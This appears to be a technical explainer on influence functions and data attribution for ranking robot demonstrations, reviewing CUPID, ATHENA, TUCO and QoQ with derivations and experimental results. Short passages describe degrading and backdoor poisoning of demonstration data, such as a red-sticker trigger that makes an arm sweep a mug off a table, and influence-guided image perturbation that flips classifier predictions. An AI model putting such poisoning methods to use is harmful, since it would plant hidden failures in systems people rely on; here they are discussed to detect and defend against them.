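# Influence functions and data attribution for finding harmful robot demonstrations

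## Demonstrations, poisoning and data attribution: the basics

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to what a trained model does. Roboticists are interested in it because many robots now learn from recordings of people operating them, and some of those recordings make the robot worse. Each recording, called a demonstration or episode, stores a single run of a task as a sequence of observations (camera images, joint positions) and the actions the operator commanded. Curation means ranking the demonstrations by a number called a curation score and discarding the worst. Researchers built these scores to filter out clumsy operation, and it is much less clear whether they also catch demonstrations that somebody planted on purpose.

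### From demonstrations to a policy

Most operators record demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person makes the decisions and the robot carries out the movements. In a cheap setup, the person moves a small "leader" arm by hand and a "follower" arm copies its joint positions. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, prices the cheapest supported arm at about €225. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the library's format.

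Behavior cloning turns such recordings into a policy, a function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. It is ordinary supervised learning. For each recorded observation s and action a, a loss ℓ(s, a; θ) measures how far the policy with parameters θ is from reproducing the action, for instance as a squared distance or as the negative log-probability of a. Training looks for the θ that makes the average over all N recorded steps as small as possible:

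L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(s, a; θ)

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large pretrained policies that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. They mostly train on the same objective, with the instruction as an extra input.

A robot's user cares about whether the policy succeeds at the task, which L(θ) does not directly measure. A rollout is one run of the trained policy on the task, in simulation or on a robot. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which ranks demonstrations by their effect on task success, assigns a return of +1 to a successful rollout and −1 to a failed one. The expected return J is the average return over the rollouts that the policy would produce, so a policy that succeeds 70% of the time has J = 0.4.

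### Why a low loss is not success

A policy trains on situations that the operator got into, but then acts in situations that its own mistakes produce. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument that these mistakes compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. That error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and ruins the remaining H − t + 1 steps of an H-step task. While ε is small, the expected number of ruined steps grows with the square of H. At a 1% error rate over 100 steps, this policy loses about 37 steps on average, compared with one step for a policy that recovers immediately.

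In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions are continuous, as they are for robot arms, a smooth deterministic policy that learns only from expert data makes larger errors in execution than on that data. Even in some stable systems, the gap is a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Predicting actions in chunks eases the problem, as do policies that generate actions by denoising random noise (diffusion policies) and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

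Error on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to success on a real robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm, and compared their error on 25 held-out demonstrations with the outcomes of 930 rollouts. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never left its rest pose. No held-out demonstration could contain this failure, because the operator always moved the arm. Ranking the policies by error put them in the wrong order, nearly upside down, partly because different policies were scored over different numbers of future steps. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal error (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts, respectively.

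Validation loss, the training loss computed on held-out demonstrations, is also an unreliable guide to when to stop training. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, fine-tuned a VLA to move a chess king in simulation. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest at about 2,000 updates, when the policy never succeeded. It then more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, reproduced the pattern with scripted demonstrations. They suspect that an overfitted policy drifts less because it stays close to the nearest recorded motion, but their evidence is indirect.

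Held-out loss can still be informative. In Cowling's study, one policy's held-out error predicted success well among rollouts in which the arm moved at all (rank correlation −0.81). But the demonstrations that raise held-out loss, which are easier to identify, are not necessarily the ones that make the robot fail, so a curator who filters by loss may throw out the wrong recordings.

### Three ways a demonstration can do harm

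**Clumsy demonstrations** are made in good faith but poorly executed. For example, a new operator putting a mug on a shelf might miss the handle twice, nudge the mug, and grasp it on the third try. The recording counts as a success, and the policy learns the fumbling too. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) compared six learning algorithms on datasets of varying quality. Flaws can also look harmless. Cowling's operators paused briefly before their first movement, and cutting the pause out of the training data took one set of matched policies from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

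A poisoned demonstration is one that someone deliberately added or altered to change what the policy learns. **Degrading poison** lowers ordinary performance. For example, a contributor might upload mug demonstrations in which the gripper opens slightly too early, causing robots trained on them to drop mugs.

**Backdoor poison** leaves ordinary performance normal. Here the contributor uploads good mug demonstrations plus a few in which a red sticker lies on the table and the arm sweeps the mug onto the floor. The trained robot shelves mugs normally unless there is a red sticker on the table, in which case it sweeps the mug onto the floor. The sticker is the trigger, and the behavior it activates is the backdoor. A word in the instruction or an unusual starting pose could also be a trigger.

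*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) similarly separates attacks that need only the training data from backdoors, which also need a trigger at test time. The first group includes both degrading poison and targeted attacks, such as one that makes a speech recognizer mishear a particular person saying a particular digit. An equivalent attack on a robot would make it drop only one particular mug. The robot's average performance would hardly change, so for curation such an attack probably belongs with backdoors.

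*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the supply of demonstrations among the attack surfaces of VLAs, because developers fine-tune these models on recordings from many, possibly unvetted sources.

### The influence function

Retraining a policy without a demonstration shows how that demonstration affected it, but this takes one training run per demonstration. Influence functions estimate the effect with less computation. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them from robust statistics into modern machine learning.

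Start with the fitted parameters θ̂, which minimize the average training loss R(θ) over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ) instead, and write θ̂(ε) for the new minimum. The gradient at a minimum is zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ̂(ε)) = 0

Next, see how far the parameters moved. Call the movement Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂. For tiny ε it is tiny too, and ∇R(θ̂(ε)) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. The term ∇R(θ̂) vanishes because θ̂ was already a minimum. Dropping products of ε and Δ leaves HΔ + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) = 0, and therefore

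Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

Last, choose a test quantity f, which can be any number that depends smoothly on the parameters: the loss on one held-out step, say, or the expected return J. By the chain rule a small movement Δ changes f by ∇fᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The factor ∇ℓ is the direction in which the example's own loss rises. Training on the example moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the data. One more example moves the parameters little in directions where the other examples constrain them tightly and R curves steeply, and moves them further where the constraint is weak. ∇f converts this movement into a change in the test quantity. A positive I means that more weight on z raises f, which is harmful if f is a loss and beneficial if f is a success rate. Deleting z sets ε = −1/n, so the predicted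 effect of deletion is −I/n. Anyone comparing scores across papers should check the sign first, because *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) writes the formula without the minus.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ, the distance in centimeters that the arm reaches before the gripper closes, and four demonstrations reached 10, 10, 10 and 14. With the loss ½(θ − y)², where y is the demonstrated reach, the best fit is the mean, 11, and H = 1. For the 14 cm demonstration, ∇ℓ = 11 − 14 = −3, so extra weight on it lengthens the reach at a rate of 3. Deleting it removes a weight of 1/4, which should shorten the reach by 3/4 = 0.75 cm. Refitting without it gives 10, a change of 1 cm, so the first-order estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size.

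Whether the 14 cm demonstration is harmful depends on the choice of f, so an influence score has no meaning until f is fixed. If the test is a mug standing at 10 cm, with f = ½(θ − 10)², then ∇f = 1 and I = +3, so the demonstration raises the error. If the mug is at 14 cm instead, then ∇f = −3 and I = −9, so the same demonstration lowers the error. A demonstration that is harmful under one f can also have no effect under another.

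Koh and Liang used influence functions both to clean data and to corrupt it. To test cleaning, they randomly flipped 10% of the labels in an email spam dataset, then ranked the examples by each one's influence on its own loss. Checking examples in that order repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest training loss first. To corrupt data, they took a dog-versus-fish image classifier in which only the top layer was retrained. They used the gradient of influence on a chosen test image's loss to alter one of the 1,800 training images, too slightly for the eye to notice. Repeating this separately for each of the 591 test images the model had classified correctly, they flipped the prediction on 335.

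### Approximations for large models

The derivation of influence functions assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and training that has reached its minimum. Neural networks generally break these assumptions. Koh and Liang added a damping term to the Hessian, H, and still measured a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes, but on a network of only 2,616 parameters. Park and colleagues test attribution methods by retraining on random subsets of the data and comparing predicted with actual outputs. Influence-function estimates did poorly on this test for standard image and language networks.

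Size is the other obstacle. For a policy with a billion parameters H would have a billion billion entries, so practical methods avoid forming it:

- *Random projections.* TRAK compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and treats the network as a linear model in the compressed features, where the matrix is small enough to invert.
- *Gradient dot products.* TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, drops H altogether and adds up dot products between training and test gradients at checkpoints saved during training; a positive product means that a training step on the example lowers the test loss.
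- *Iterative inverse-Hessian products.* Conjugate gradients and related solvers compute H⁻¹ times one vector by repeated multiplication, without ever storing H, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that a more accurate product can significantly improve the attribution.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) ranks Wang and colleagues' solver near the top for fidelity, TRAK lower, and plain gradient similarity last. Agia and colleagues use TRAK for their robot policies to save computation.

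### Judging a score: AUROC and the removal budget

A curation score ranks demonstrations, and the removal budget is the number or share that the curator discards from the bad end of the ranking. Researchers test a score on data in which they already know which demonstrations are bad. A common measure of ranking quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random bad demonstration as worse than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

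Two scores can have the same AUROC but lead a curator to remove different numbers of bad demonstrations. Suppose two of ten demonstrations are bad, which gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one bad and one good demonstration. AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the bad demonstration is ranked as worse. If one score places the bad demonstrations first and fourth from the worst end, they rank as worse than eight and six good ones respectively, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. If another score places them second and third, each ranks as worse than seven good ones, and AUROC is again 0.875. With a removal budget of one, the curator removes a bad demonstration using the first score and a good one using the second. With a budget of three, the curator removes one bad demonstration using the first score and both using the second.

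A score built to find clumsy demonstrations might also find degrading poison, which lowers the task success that a method like CUPID estimates. It may miss backdoor poison, which need not lower task success until its trigger appears. Nobody seems to have published a test of a robot curation score against a backdoor.

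## Scoring a demonstration by its effect on task success

Agia and colleagues measure a demonstration's effect on task success by using the expected return J as the test quantity in the influence function. Their method, CUPID, ranks demonstrations by performance influence, which is the influence of a whole demonstration on J. Because J depends on the physical world as well as on the policy, it can't be differentiated directly like a training loss.

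### The procedure

CUPID starts from an ordinary trained policy and needs a modest number of test runs:

1. Train a base policy on all n demonstrations by behavior cloning.
2. Run the policy m times and label each rollout +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.
3. Take every step of every demonstration together with every step of every rollout. For each such pair, estimate how much extra training weight on the demonstrated step would raise the probability of the action that the policy took in the rollout.
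4. Multiply each estimate by the label of its rollout, add up the results for each demonstration, and average over the rollouts.
5. Sort the demonstrations by this score. To filter a training set, remove the k lowest. To choose from a new batch, add the k highest. Then retrain.

The only human judgment required is whether each rollout succeeded. Labeling the demonstrations by success would not distinguish them, because every demonstration in these datasets completes its task.

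### Why the method needs no model of the environment

Let a demonstration ξ have T steps, and let its loss be the average over them, ℓ(ξ; θ) = (1/T) Σ ℓ(s, a; θ). Now train with a small extra weight ε on this loss. Definition 1 of Agia and colleagues makes performance influence the rate at which the expected return changes:

I(ξ) = dJ/dε at ε = 0 = −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

This is the general influence formula with J as the test quantity, where H is again the Hessian of the training loss. H⁻¹ and ∇ℓ(ξ) depend only on the policy and the recorded data, but ∇J is harder to compute.

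J averages the return R(τ) over all the rollouts τ that the policy might produce, each counted with its probability p(τ), so J = Σ p(τ) R(τ). Only the probabilities depend on θ, which gives ∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ). In this form the sum is useless in practice, because it runs over every conceivable rollout and is not an average that one could estimate from a sample. But the chain rule gives ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p can be replaced by p ∇log p:

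∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

The sum again weights each rollout by its probability, so it is an average over rollouts and can be estimated from the m rollouts available.

The logarithm also gets rid of the physics. The probability of a rollout is a long product: the probability of the starting state, then the policy's probability of its first action, then the environment's probability of the next state, and so on to the end. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the environment do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero, and what remains is

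∇log p(τ) = Σ ∇log π(a′|s′)

where the sum runs over the steps (s′, a′) of the rollout and π(a′|s′) is the policy's probability of taking action a′ in state s′. How mugs slide and grippers slip still matters, but only through which rollouts happened and how they ended. Reinforcement learning has long used the same step, in an algorithm called REINFORCE.

Agia and colleagues define the action influence of a demonstrated step (s, a) on a rollout step (s′, a′) as

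A = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

A positive A means that more weight on the demonstrated step makes the rollout action more likely. Putting the pieces together gives their Proposition 1:

I(ξ) = average over rollouts τ of (R(τ)/T) Σ Σ A

with one sum over the steps of the rollout and the other over the steps of the demonstration. The proof rests on the same assumptions as the influence function itself, so for a real neural network the proposition is a guide to building an estimator and does not guarantee its accuracy.

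### A worked score

Suppose a curator has collected two rollouts, one success and one failure. For a particular demonstration, the action influences add up (after division by T) to 0.4 on the successful rollout and 0.9 on the failed one. Extra weight on the demonstration would make both rollouts more likely, but it supports the failure more. Its score is

(0.4 − 0.9)/2 = −0.25

and it is a candidate for removal. In a dataset of 100 demonstrations, the predicted effect of deleting it is a rise in J of 0.25/100 = 0.0025. Since J = 2p − 1 for a success probability p, this amounts to about an eighth of a percentage point. Nobody could detect such a change by retraining once, and the experiments below remove or add many demonstrations at a time.

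A demonstration can also score well by making a failure less likely. If its influence is 0 on the successful rollout and −0.3 on the failed one, it scores +0.15. If its influence on both rollouts is close to zero, its score is close to zero whatever it contains.

CUPID predicts the effect of a group of demonstrations by adding the individual predictions. If effects are additive, the best k demonstrations to remove are the k with the lowest scores, so sorting the scores is enough to choose them.

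### Scoring a diffusion policy

Agia and colleagues mostly tested diffusion policies. These produce an action over many denoising steps, so log π(a′|s′) has no convenient formula. An obvious substitute is the negative of the training loss, which measures how well the network predicts the noise mixed into an action. They found that this substitute works poorly, because the training steps with the highest influence rarely resembled the rollout steps they were supposed to explain.

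Instead, following earlier work on image generators, they replace both the log-probability of the rollout action and the loss on the demonstrated action with the squared size of the network's noise prediction, averaged over 64 random draws of noise. This seems strange because the quantity never compares the prediction with the correct answer. The justification is mostly that, in earlier experiments on diffusion models, influences computed this way tracked the real effect of leaving out examples better than influences computed from the loss.

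The rest of the method is TRAK. Agia and colleagues compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers and use a single trained policy, although averaging over several would probably be more accurate. With 200 demonstrations and 100 rollouts of 200 steps each, there are 800 million pairs of steps but only 60,000 gradients to compute. Once the gradients are computed, each pair requires only a product of short vectors. Agia and colleagues estimate that scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

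### The quality term

With few rollouts, the estimate of performance influence is noisy because, as in REINFORCE, a handful of lucky or unlucky runs can dominate the average. As a possible remedy, Agia and colleagues tested a variant called CUPID-QUALITY, which adds a score that doesn't depend on rollout outcomes and penalizes demonstrations with extreme influence values.

For each rollout step, the steps of a demonstration have a lowest and a highest influence. The quality score is the largest of these lows within a rollout minus the smallest of the highs, averaged over rollouts. For example, if a rollout has two steps and a demonstration's influences range from −0.1 to 0.2 on one and from 0 to 0.3 on the other, its quality score is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. If they range from −2 to 1.5 and from −1.8 to 1.7, the score is −1.8 − 1.5 = −3.3, which is much worse. CUPID-QUALITY converts the quality score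 and the score for effect on task success to a common scale from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weight.

The quality term is based on the assumption that erratic influence indicates erratic operation. This is often right when the task needs precision and the bad demonstrations are clumsy. But a demonstration can also stand out because it shows a rarer and better way of doing the task, in which case the quality term counts against it. Both cases occur in the experiments.

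### Mixed-quality data in simulation

RoboMimic is a simulated benchmark with recordings from several human operators and labels for how well each operator performed. Agia and colleagues used three of its tasks, Lift (pick up a cube), Square (put a square nut on a peg) and Transport (pass an object between two arms). Each task had 300 demonstrations. They filtered random subsets of about two thirds of the data and started selection from about one third. Each method could use 100 rollouts. They then retrained policies on the curated data, measured success over 500 rollouts per policy and averaged the results over three random seeds.

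DemInf, a baseline that estimates quality from the recordings alone, kept the demonstrations with the best human labels, but policies trained on CUPID's choices matched or beat those trained on DemInf's. CUPID-QUALITY did best overall. In three of five comparisons it beat an "oracle" that picked demonstrations by the human labels, so a demonstration that looks good to a person does not always help the policy. Agia and colleagues also tried ranking demonstrations by the policy's loss, by its uncertainty and by the diversity of states or actions, but left these methods out of the comparison because they performed relatively poorly.

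The benefit of curation varied by task. On Transport, the hardest of the three, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations beat the published diffusion policy. On Lift, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, and the policy trained on all of it also succeeded every time. On Square, removing almost any demonstration, including many that the human labels rated as poor, lowered success. CUPID ranks demonstrations but does not determine how many to remove, and Agia and colleagues list the choice of this number, k, as an open problem. Routinely discarding the worst 20% would do no harm on Lift but would probably make the Square policy worse.

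### Clumsiness, brittle strategies and a misleading background

The experiments on a real Franka robot arm are smaller, with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, 25 rollouts for scoring and another 25 to measure each retrained policy. The data has different problems in each of the three tasks.

In the **Figure-8** task, the robot ties a rope in a figure-eight pattern around a cleat. The 160 demonstrations are split equally among four quality tiers. The worse ones contain uneven progress, retries and recoveries, the ordinary clumsiness that curation scores were designed to detect. CUPID improved the base policy's success rate by 38%, averaged over filtering and selection, and adding the quality term raised it further.

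In the TuckBox task, the robot has to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slides the bin, and in 40 the operator first picks it up and sets it down in front of the shelf. At test time Agia and colleagues changed the weight distribution inside the bin. This change is not visible on camera and makes sliding unreliable. The base policy always slid the bin and always failed. After curation with CUPID, the policy picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts, about as well as an oracle that favored the pick-up demonstrations.

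DemInf and CUPID-QUALITY did badly here. The pick-up demonstrations vary more from one to the next, so both methods treated them as low quality and removed them along with the sliding ones. The retrained policies still used sliding. Another baseline, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell successful rollouts from failed ones, so it could not run without a successful rollout.

The TuckBox result is good, but Proposition 1 does not really explain it. If a policy fails in every possible rollout, J is −1 and stays at −1 under any tiny change in the weights, so the true performance influence of every demonstration is zero. The formula also gives zero, because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log p(τ) zero, and multiplying by a constant return of −1 doesn't change that. The useful ranking therefore probably comes from the substitute for the log-probability. With that substitute,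 the score acts more like a measure of similarity, and the lowest-ranked demonstrations are those whose gradients resemble the gradients of the failed rollouts. These were the sliding demonstrations, because the policy had only ever slid the bin.

**Bookshelf.** The robot pulls a target book off a shelf. If the book stands alone, a horizontal pull works. If another book lies on top, the robot has to pull vertically or the upper book falls. The 120 demonstrations tie the motion to an irrelevant cue:

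| Scene | Background | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Book stacked on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Book stacked on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

A policy can do fairly well on this data by pulling horizontally whenever the background is white. All the tests used a white background, and the base policy succeeded in 44% of rollouts, often pulling horizontally with a book on top. CUPID removed many of the horizontal pulls on white backgrounds and raised success to 84%. With 25 rollouts per policy, that is 21 successes instead of 11, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Demo-SCORE appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them but did not cause them. DemInf and CUPID-QUALITY favored the more uniform horizontal pulls and achieved almost nothing.

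Of these experiments, Bookshelf is the closest to a backdoor. The white background acts like an accidental trigger for the wrong motion, and the demonstrations responsible are all competent. But CUPID could find them because the cue was present in every rollout and caused visible failures, whereas an attacker would choose a trigger that doesn't appear in normal test runs.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) restates the method and presents it as a way to explain failures. A monitor running on the robot can detect that the policy is going wrong but gives little insight into why. CUPID identifies the demonstrations from which the policy learned the behavior.

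### How many rollouts the ranking needs

Curation needs scores only accurate enough to rank most harmful demonstrations below most helpful ones. To see how many rollouts this takes, Agia and colleagues repeated the RoboMimic scoring with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 rollouts. The curated datasets stopped changing much at 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square, and at 50 to 100 on Transport. They judged stability by the human quality labels of the selected data and did not retrain a policy for each rollout count. These numbers are a rough guide because the labels track success only loosely. They also warn that scores from few rollouts may have high variance.

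Detecting rare failures takes more rollouts. If a policy fails in 2% of its runs, the probability that 25 rollouts contain no failure is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. In that case, the score doesn't penalize the demonstrations that cause the failure.

### Curated data for a different policy

CUPID scores demonstrations for the policy that produced the rollouts, and the same data might affect another policy differently. To check this, Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on the Figure-8 and TuckBox data, once with the base datasets and once with the datasets that CUPID had curated using a small diffusion policy.

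π₀ could not complete either task reliably when trained on the base data. It did much better with the curated data, so its broad pretraining had not taught it to ignore bad demonstrations. This makes sense for faults in the recordings themselves, such as fumbling with a rope or sliding a bin that should be lifted. But the transfer was not perfect. π₀ outperformed the diffusion policy on the base data but did about as well or slightly worse on the curated data. Curating data with a small policy and then training a large one on it is still an attractive way to save computation.

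### What ranking one demonstration at a time misses

Adding up individual scores ignores how demonstrations interact. Suppose that, of three successful rollouts, demonstrations A and B each support only the first, by 0.9, and C supports only the second, by 0.8. If only two demonstrations can be kept, CUPID keeps A and B, although B may add little once A is in the dataset. Agia and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of greedy selection and expect it to matter most when the curated set is large.

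Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *TUCO*. They record each demonstration's influence on every rollout as a list of numbers, then split the list into two parts. One part is proportional to the list of returns and is equivalent to the CUPID score. The remainder shows which rollouts the demonstration affects. Their algorithm builds the dataset one demonstration at a time, giving a bonus to candidates whose remainder differs from those already chosen. Because being different doesn't make a demonstration useful on its own, the algorithm first excludes candidates with a negative score or almost no connection to success.

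On Square, this beat CUPID by 14.2 percentage points when both methods removed half of the training set, and by 15.8 points when both selected 10% of a candidate pool. The half-size dataset also did better than the full one. Despite the earlier finding about Square, many of its demonstrations may therefore be dispensable, but only in combinations that a simple ranking does not find. Square may be an unusually favorable case, though. In tests that transferred data between two simulators, the full method gained only 2.1 points on average over CUPID's ranking, and 3.0 points when the budget was a quarter of the data or less.

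The same experiments also provide a check on CUPID by people who were trying to beat it. Zhu and colleagues had ten real demonstrations for each of three tasks and wanted to add 600 of 1,200 simulated ones. Over 40 real trials per task, the policies succeeded at these average rates:

| Simulated demonstrations added | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 25.8% |
| 600 at random | 25.8% |
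| 600 most similar to successful rollouts | 38.3% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 73.3% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 85.8% |

The similarity method compares states and CUPID compares gradients, so the gap between them shows that the influence estimates measure more than whether a demonstration visits the same states as a successful run. All ten scoring rollouts for each task were successes, so in this experiment, too, the scores were not derivatives of the return. Zhu and colleagues describe the scores as support for the observed successful behavior.

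### Scaling to a large model and 50 tasks

The diffusion policies in the CUPID experiments have around 24 million parameters, and each learned a single task. π₀ has 3.3 billion parameters, and developers often fine-tune it on many tasks at once. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts CUPID to this setting. It keeps CUPID's weighting of influences by +1 and −1, but computes the influences differently and changes how they are compared across tasks.

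Compressing the gradients takes most of the computation. For one linear layer of a network, the gradient on a training step is a large matrix, the product of a column of error signals and a row of inputs to the layer. ATHENA compresses the column and the row separately and then multiplies them, so it never has to build the large matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, compressing the full gradient of a million entries to 4,096 numbers with an ordinary random projection takes about 4 billion multiplications. Compressing the column and the row to 64 numbers each and then multiplying them takes about 132,000.

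ATHENA also saves computation by inverting the Hessian only along the few directions in which the compressed gradients vary most.

Xu and colleagues timed both versions on 50 tasks with about 560,500 recorded steps:

| Stage | Without shortcuts (GPU-hours) | ATHENA (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing gradients | 8,004.6 | 23.2 |
| Inverting the Hessian | 50.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 8,054.6 | 25.7 |

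The shortcuts reduce the computation from eleven months on a single GPU to about a day, a 313-fold speedup. Part of the speedup comes from the slow version's poor fit to the hardware, since it ran out of memory unless it processed one step at a time. The figures also exclude the rollouts, and Xu and colleagues name the burden of collecting these on physical robots for every task as a remaining obstacle. They judge the shortcuts by how well the retrained policies perform, not by how closely the fast scores agree with the slow ones.

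Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because some tasks produce larger gradients than others. In an experiment with six real-robot tasks and 120 demonstrations of each, ranking all the demonstrations together and keeping two thirds of them left 115 of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls. ATHENA therefore ranks each demonstration twice, by its influence on rollouts of its own task and by its influence on rollouts of all the other tasks. It converts both ranks to numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies them. This made the number of demonstrations kept from each task roughly balanced.

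Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned π₀ on what remained of 2,500 simulated demonstrations, and trained its successor, π₀.₅, on the same subsets. The table gives average success over the 50 tasks, both in scenes like those in the training data ("clean") and in scenes with randomized appearance and layout.

| Share removed | π₀, clean | π₀, randomized | π₀.₅, clean | π₀.₅, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
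| 0% | 43.4% | 15.4% | 57.0% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 44.7% | 17.7% | 67.3% | 37.8% |
| 25% | 42.0% | 14.8% | 64.2% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 17.3% | 63.3% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 35.4% | 12.4% | 53.9% | 26.7% |
| 90% | 23.9% | 9.7% | 37.9% | 16.8% |

π₀ did about as well with half of the data as with all of it. The improvements over the full dataset were only one or two points, and removing 25% of the data did slightly worse than removing 50%, so differences of this size probably mean little.

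The gains for π₀.₅ are much larger, but more than half of the average gain in clean scenes comes from four tasks on which the full-data policy did strangely badly. After 10% of the data was removed, success rose from 6% to 91% at clicking a bell, from 3% to 80% at hitting a block with a hammer, from 22% to 100% at clicking an alarm clock, and from 14% to 92% at opening a laptop. On the bell task, the full-data policy succeeded in 6% of clean scenes but 85% of randomized ones, which are meant to be harder. This looks more like a problem with that run than the effect of bad demonstrations. A comparison with randomly thinned data would help to settle this, but the results for π₀.₅ do not include one.

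How much filtering helps also seems to depend on redundancy in the dataset. Filtering made little difference on three tasks with only 150 demonstrations in total. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the pool to 1,650 demonstrations from clean and randomized scenes, removing half of them raised success from 36.3% to 48.3% in clean scenes and from 37.0% to 42.3% in randomized ones.

On the real robot, with 25 trials for each of the six tasks, π₀ succeeded in 90 of 150 trials (60.0%) when trained on all 720 demonstrations and in 102 (68.0%) when trained on the two thirds that ATHENA kept. Chance alone could produce that gap. There is firmer evidence that the choice of demonstrations mattered, since π₀ succeeded in 50.0% of trials when trained on a random two thirds and in 47.3% when trained on the shortest demonstrations, a common stand-in for quality.

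One of the six tasks resembles Bookshelf. The robot must move a box under a shelf, dragging it if the way is clear and lifting it if there is an obstacle. In about half of the demonstrations the operator drags the box, always in a scene with a dark tablecloth and clutter. A policy can therefore learn to drag whenever it sees these cues, and push the box into the obstacle when there is one. When Xu and colleagues curated the demonstrations for this task alone, the share with both clutter and an obstacle went up, and success rose from 52% to 74%. As with Bookshelf, the robot had been making this mistake in its test runs before curation.

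## Scoring a demonstration against a small trusted set

CUPID and ATHENA need rollouts, and on a physical robot someone has to set up, watch and label each one. Other methods replace the rollouts with a trusted set, a few demonstrations that the curator assumes to be good. A demonstration scores well if training on it would help the policy reproduce the trusted ones. This takes no robot time, but the score depends on held-out loss, which can be a poor predictor of task success.

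### When two gradients agree

Training on one demonstrated step (s, a) moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss on that step and η is the learning rate. If v is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, the trusted loss changes by approximately

−η vᵀg

The dot product vᵀg compares the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, v, with the gradient of the loss on the demonstration, g. If it is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and a small training step on the demonstration lowers the loss on the trusted set. If it is negative, the step makes the policy worse at imitating the trusted set. TracIn uses the same dot products.

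The policy in the earlier example has one parameter, how far the arm reaches before the gripper closes. It currently reaches 11 cm and a trusted demonstration reached 10 cm, so v = 11 − 10 = 1. A demonstration that reached 14 cm has g = −3, and its product with v is −3, so training on it raises the trusted loss. One that reached 9 cm has g = 2 and a product of +2. But a botched demonstration that stopped at 2 cm has g = 9 and gets the best score of the three, +9, because training on it also shortens the reach.

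Dividing each gradient by its length turns the product into a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. The 9 cm and 2 cm demonstrations now both score +1. Normalizing keeps large gradients from dominating. This matters for VLAs that learn to turn random noise into actions, because the length of their gradients depends partly on the noise drawn. But the score measures only the direction of an update, so a high score doesn't mean the demonstrated action was right.

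### QoQ: the best match among the trusted steps

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, turned gradient similarity into a curation score called QoQ:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations by behavior cloning.
2. For every step in the training data and in the trusted set, compute the gradient of log π(a|s) and divide it by its length. Call the result u(s, a).
3. Compare each training step with every trusted step (s′, a′) and keep the highest similarity, q(s, a) = max u(s′, a′)ᵀu(s, a).
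4. Average q over all the steps of each demonstration.
5. Keep the N demonstrations with the highest averages and retrain.

In step 3, the usual influence formula would average over the trusted steps. CUPID does something similar when every rollout succeeds, because it then sums a demonstration step's influence over all the rollout steps. But most of these comparisons are irrelevant. A trusted step in which the arm sets a mug down is of little use for judging whether another operator grasped the mug well, and its similarity to the grasp is mostly noise.

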